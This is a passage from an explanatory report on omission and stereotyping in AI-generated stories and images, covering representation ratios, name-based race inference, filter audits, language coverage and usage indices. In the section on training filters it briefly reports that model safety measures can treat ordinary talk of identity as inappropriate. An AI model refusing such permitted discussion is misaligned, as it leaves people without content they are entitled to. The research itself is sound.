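| American lawyers | 5% | 0.80 |
| All Americans | 12% | 0.33 |
| Four racial groups in equal parts | 25% | 0.16 |
| A city where most residents are Black | 60% | 0.07 |

Comparing the pictures with actual lawyers shows whether the model exaggerates the profession's imbalance, and here it does so only slightly. But a child who asks for a picture of a lawyer will still rarely see a Black one, and comparing the pictures with all Americans shows this gap. For fiction, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) suggests comparing a model's characters with those in human work such as Netflix sitcoms. A model could match the sitcoms and still omit everyone their writers omit. Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of reference population to the schools and companies that use the models. An evaluator can at least publish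 ratios for several populations, so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, want evaluators to also justify their choice of comparison. They say an output erases something if it gives that thing less emphasis than a better alternative would, where a better alternative is one that does less to repeat an undesirable social or historical pattern. The evaluator therefore has to describe the better output and name the pattern. Liu and colleagues criticise a 2023 study that measured how likely a model was to complete the phrase "I am from" with each country's name. The study compared the results with where the world's English speakers live, and Liu and colleagues can't tell why it used that reference instead of, say, where the model's users come from.

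Some tasks come with a reference that shows whom the output should mention. If an article reports that police officers shot a man, and a model's summary says he died in an "officer-involved shooting", that one summary is enough to show that the model left out who shot him. Evaluators can also check whether a model names the author of a quotation, because the author is known. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models left out the author's name less often when the author was White. The gap appeared even when models were asked for the name, though they then omitted far fewer names overall.

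### Counting characters in 500,000 stories

Shieh and colleagues carried out the largest early study of omission in open-ended stories. In 2023 they asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, for stories of up to 100 words about Americans in 50 everyday situations at school, at work and in relationships. Each situation had a neutral version, such as two romantic partners going on a date, and a version in which one character has more power or skill than another, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model and measured omission by comparing the neutral stories with US census figures.

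| Characters in neutral stories | Median representation ratio |
|---|---|
| White | 1.25 to 1.34 |
| Other racial groups | 0.22 to 0.66 |
| Non-binary | 0.10 |
| Couples other than a man and a woman | 0.04 to 0.28 |

The lowest racial figure was for Middle Eastern and North African characters at work. Women were slightly overrepresented, at 1.07.

The stories rarely stated anyone's race, so the researchers inferred it from first names, mostly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had reported their own race. They divided each character among racial groups in the same proportions as the people with that name in the data. A character named Maria, for instance, counts as 0.72 of a Latino character because 72 percent of the Marias are Latino.

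This method inflates the White ratio a little. White people make up 63.9 percent of the Florida voters but 59.3 percent of the census population, so a model that drew names at random from the voter file would have a White ratio of about 1.08. The measured ratios are well above that, so White people are still overrepresented, though somewhat less than it appears.

Splitting characters can also make a group seem present when no reader would notice it. The highest ratio among the other racial groups, 0.66, belongs to Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders at work, but the models produced almost no names with more than a 24 percent chance of belonging to that group. Suppose each of 1,000 characters has a name that belongs to a Pacific Islander one time in 500. The method counts two Pacific Islanders. If the group is 0.3 percent of the population, we would expect three, so the ratio is 0.67 even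 though every character's name almost always belongs to someone outside the group. An evaluator should therefore also report how many characters have names that readers would associate with the group.

### When more appearances bring more stereotypes

A higher ratio is not an improvement if the extra characters all play the same demeaning role. These are the counts for five names in Shieh and colleagues' classroom stories.

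| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

The models' stories contain more Marias (14,494) than Johns (14,159), but 94 percent of the Marias are struggling students. An evaluator who looked only at these totals might conclude that the models represent Latinos well. In one story, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class. Shieh and colleagues measure this imbalance with a second ratio, a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones, which is about 37 for the name Maria.

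Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same stories for characters with a stated foreign nationality or heritage. They report that such characters appear in 1.8 percent of neutral stories, whereas 14.3 percent of Americans were born abroad. However, the 1.8 percent is 210 of the 11,830 neutral stories that mention a foreign country. Those 210 are under 0.1 percent of all 250,000 neutral stories. Neither percentage can be fairly compared with the 14.3 percent, because there is little reason to state where a character was born in a very short story.

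Their comparison of roles is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how often stories mention nationality. In stories with unequal characters, the foreign character was the weaker one 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times. Italians made up 42 percent of the stronger foreign characters, and nearly all of them taught someone to cook Italian food.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how varied the roles were using entropy, a statistic we can convert into the number of equally common roles that would give the same variety. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine had the equivalent of about 7 roles out of a possible 150, and 59 percent of these characters were new employees mentored by an American software developer. Characters from a group of countries that included China and Mexico had the equivalent of about 25 roles.

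*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a study in which disabled people assessed generated images of disability. The images often showed wheelchair users, or people who looked sad or lonely. If a developer found that disabled people appeared too rarely and instructed the model to include more of them, the model could produce more of these same images.

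### Newer text and image models

Developers can change who appears in a model's outputs, but correcting for gender doesn't help groups that nobody thought to check. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women even in some jobs that men dominate, perhaps because its developer had tried to reduce bias.

For example, Sojib and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 write stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. They asked for a third of the stories to be about "a younger adult", a third about "an older adult" and a third about "a person". In the 198 stories about "a person", the median protagonist was 30 and only 6 percent were between 40 and 59. If a third of adults are in that age range, as is roughly true in the United States, the representation ratio is 0.18. Only 15 protagonists were 60 or over, and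 all of them came from Gemini.

Only 24 percent of the stories stated an age, so the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimate the rest from clues such as career stage. That model may share the tendency to treat unnamed adults as young, but the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age.

Asking for stories about particular groups would not have revealed the gap. Almost all the "younger" protagonists were under 30, and most of the "older" ones were at least 70. An evaluator who checked both sets for insulting language could conclude that the test covered age, although hardly anyone in it was 50. Another problem with the stories about older adults was that younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55 percent of them, and people of the same age in only 8 percent.

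Mucher and colleagues tested three image generators, Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, all fast, cheap versions of their developers' models. They had each model generate 100 portraits for each of 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore", and compared the results with census data for the place, occupation or surname in the prompt. All three models underrepresented Black people relative to the census data. Only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures showed people classified as Black, and it fell short of the census share on every prompt where that share was above 5 percent.

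The researchers score each model by *total variation distance*, which adds up the gaps between each group's share of the pictures and its share of the population, then halves the total. If a city is 60 percent Black, 30 percent white and 10 percent Asian, and the pictures are 10, 80 and 10 percent, the distance is (50 + 50 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50 percentage points, or 0.5, which means half the pictures would have to change to match the city.

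Stable Diffusion did worst by this measure, at 0.45, compared with 0.31 for each of the other models. But its mix of people was closer to the world's population, which has a much larger Asian share than the US population. The people it drew as Black also had much darker skin on average than the people the other models drew as Black. A school therefore can't work out from a single distance which groups its pupils won't see.

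Mucher and colleagues also had to use software, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to guess race from the pictures, and they checked 300 of its answers themselves. Gemini agreed well with the two human checkers overall but poorly for Hispanic people, on whom the checkers also often disagreed. The audit counted Native Americans and Pacific Islanders as "other", so it would not show if an image model never drew either group.

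### What filters remove from training text

Part of the omission may begin before training, when developers use automatic filters to discard much of the text they collect from the web. Some filters drop any page containing a blocklisted word. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an audit of African American Language in training data, lists others that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or use a language model to rate each page's quality.

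In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist for C4, a widely used collection of web text, removed a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities. Later auditors examined quality filters. To learn whose writing a filter removes, they need to know who wrote it, which most web pages don't reveal. *AboutMe* (2024) therefore ran ten filters on pages where website owners describe themselves. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which audits similar filters for images and their captions, reports that the filters in *AboutMe* removed pages at different rates depending on the topic and the owner's region. It also describes a test in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to approve text from larger, urban and wealthier schools.

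A filter can change who describes a group as well as how often the group comes up. Suppose members of a minority wrote half of 100,000 pages about it, and outsiders wrote the other half. If a filter keeps 20 percent of the members' pages and 50 percent of the outsiders', 10,000 and 25,000 remain. The members' share falls from 50 to 29 percent, so the model will learn about the minority mostly from outsiders. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes this shift as a source of misrepresentation. The shift may help explain why the characters who do appear are so often stereotypes.

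*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most harmful text survives quality filters, which weakens the argument that this loss makes models safer. The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers, warns that filters that look directly for hate speech can be biased against writing by and about marginalised communities.

These audits show what filters remove, but they don't prove that the filters caused the omissions in stories and pictures, because later steps can contribute too. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *We Don't Talk About That*, generated stories in Swedish and English and found that models often defaulted to dominant identities, and that safety measures could treat talk of identity as inappropriate. A developer could find where a group is lost by comparing its share of the raw text, the filtered text, and the model's outputs before and after safety training.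 Outsiders usually can't, because developers often describe their filters too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them.

### Languages without training text or tests

When a language has little text online, developers have little data to train on and evaluators have little material for building tests. The model then performs badly in that language, and no published score reflects it.

Testing only in English isn't enough. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories that 23 models wrote in 10 languages. Harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and they targeted groups that matter locally. An English test could therefore miss a stereotype that appears only in Hindi stories. The study is unusually broad, but it still covers only 10 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

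Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time in each of ten tested languages and 30 percent of the time in an eleventh that nobody tests. Its published average would be 90 percent even if its accuracy in the eleventh fell to zero. This is another case of coverage error, except that the test omits languages instead of people. A developer should publish the list of tested languages next to the average, along with the share of the target population that speaks at least one of them well.

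Translating an English test is an easy first step, but the translation keeps the original's assumptions about which groups to check. The methods for inferring identity are also hard to transfer to other countries. Shieh and colleagues relied on millions of names with self-reported race, and few countries publish similar data.

### What usage data cannot show

AI companies know a lot about who uses their models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes regular reports on use by country. In September 2025, it introduced an index that is a representation ratio for users instead of characters. The index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population.

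| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) lists India among the five countries with the most total Claude use, but India ranks that high largely because it has so many people.

Anthropic's Economic Index shows that Nigerians use Claude much less than the country's population would predict. The index doesn't show whether they can't get the service, don't want it or have given up on it. Anthropic reports that income per person explains the differences in use between countries well, though *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. Even if income predicts use, that wouldn't show how many people in a poor country had tried Claude and found it useless.

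Anthropic gets its other measures, such as how often Claude completes a task successfully, by asking Claude about anonymised conversations. The January report used a million conversations from its apps and a million records from business customers' software, all from one week in November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Someone who gave up on Claude in October is in neither sample. Her departure can raise the measured success rate, as with the speech recogniser that lost its worst-served users.

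A model can also harm people who have never used it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a pilot project in which the US Department of Homeland Security trained immigration officers by having them practise interviews with refugees simulated by generative AI. The researchers did not test that system, but if its refugees were as uniform as the foreign characters in their study, officers could learn to expect one kind of story and doubt a real applicant whose story was different. The usage log would contain only the officer's practice session, which might show no sign of a problem.

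An evaluator would have to study the simulated refugees directly. The evaluator could generate several hundred, count their nationalities and reasons for fleeing, and compare these with real asylum claims. Sojib and colleagues recommend involving older adults in judging stories about later life. The same approach would work here, and people who have been through asylum interviews could point out what the simulations leave out, including experiences that official records have no category for.
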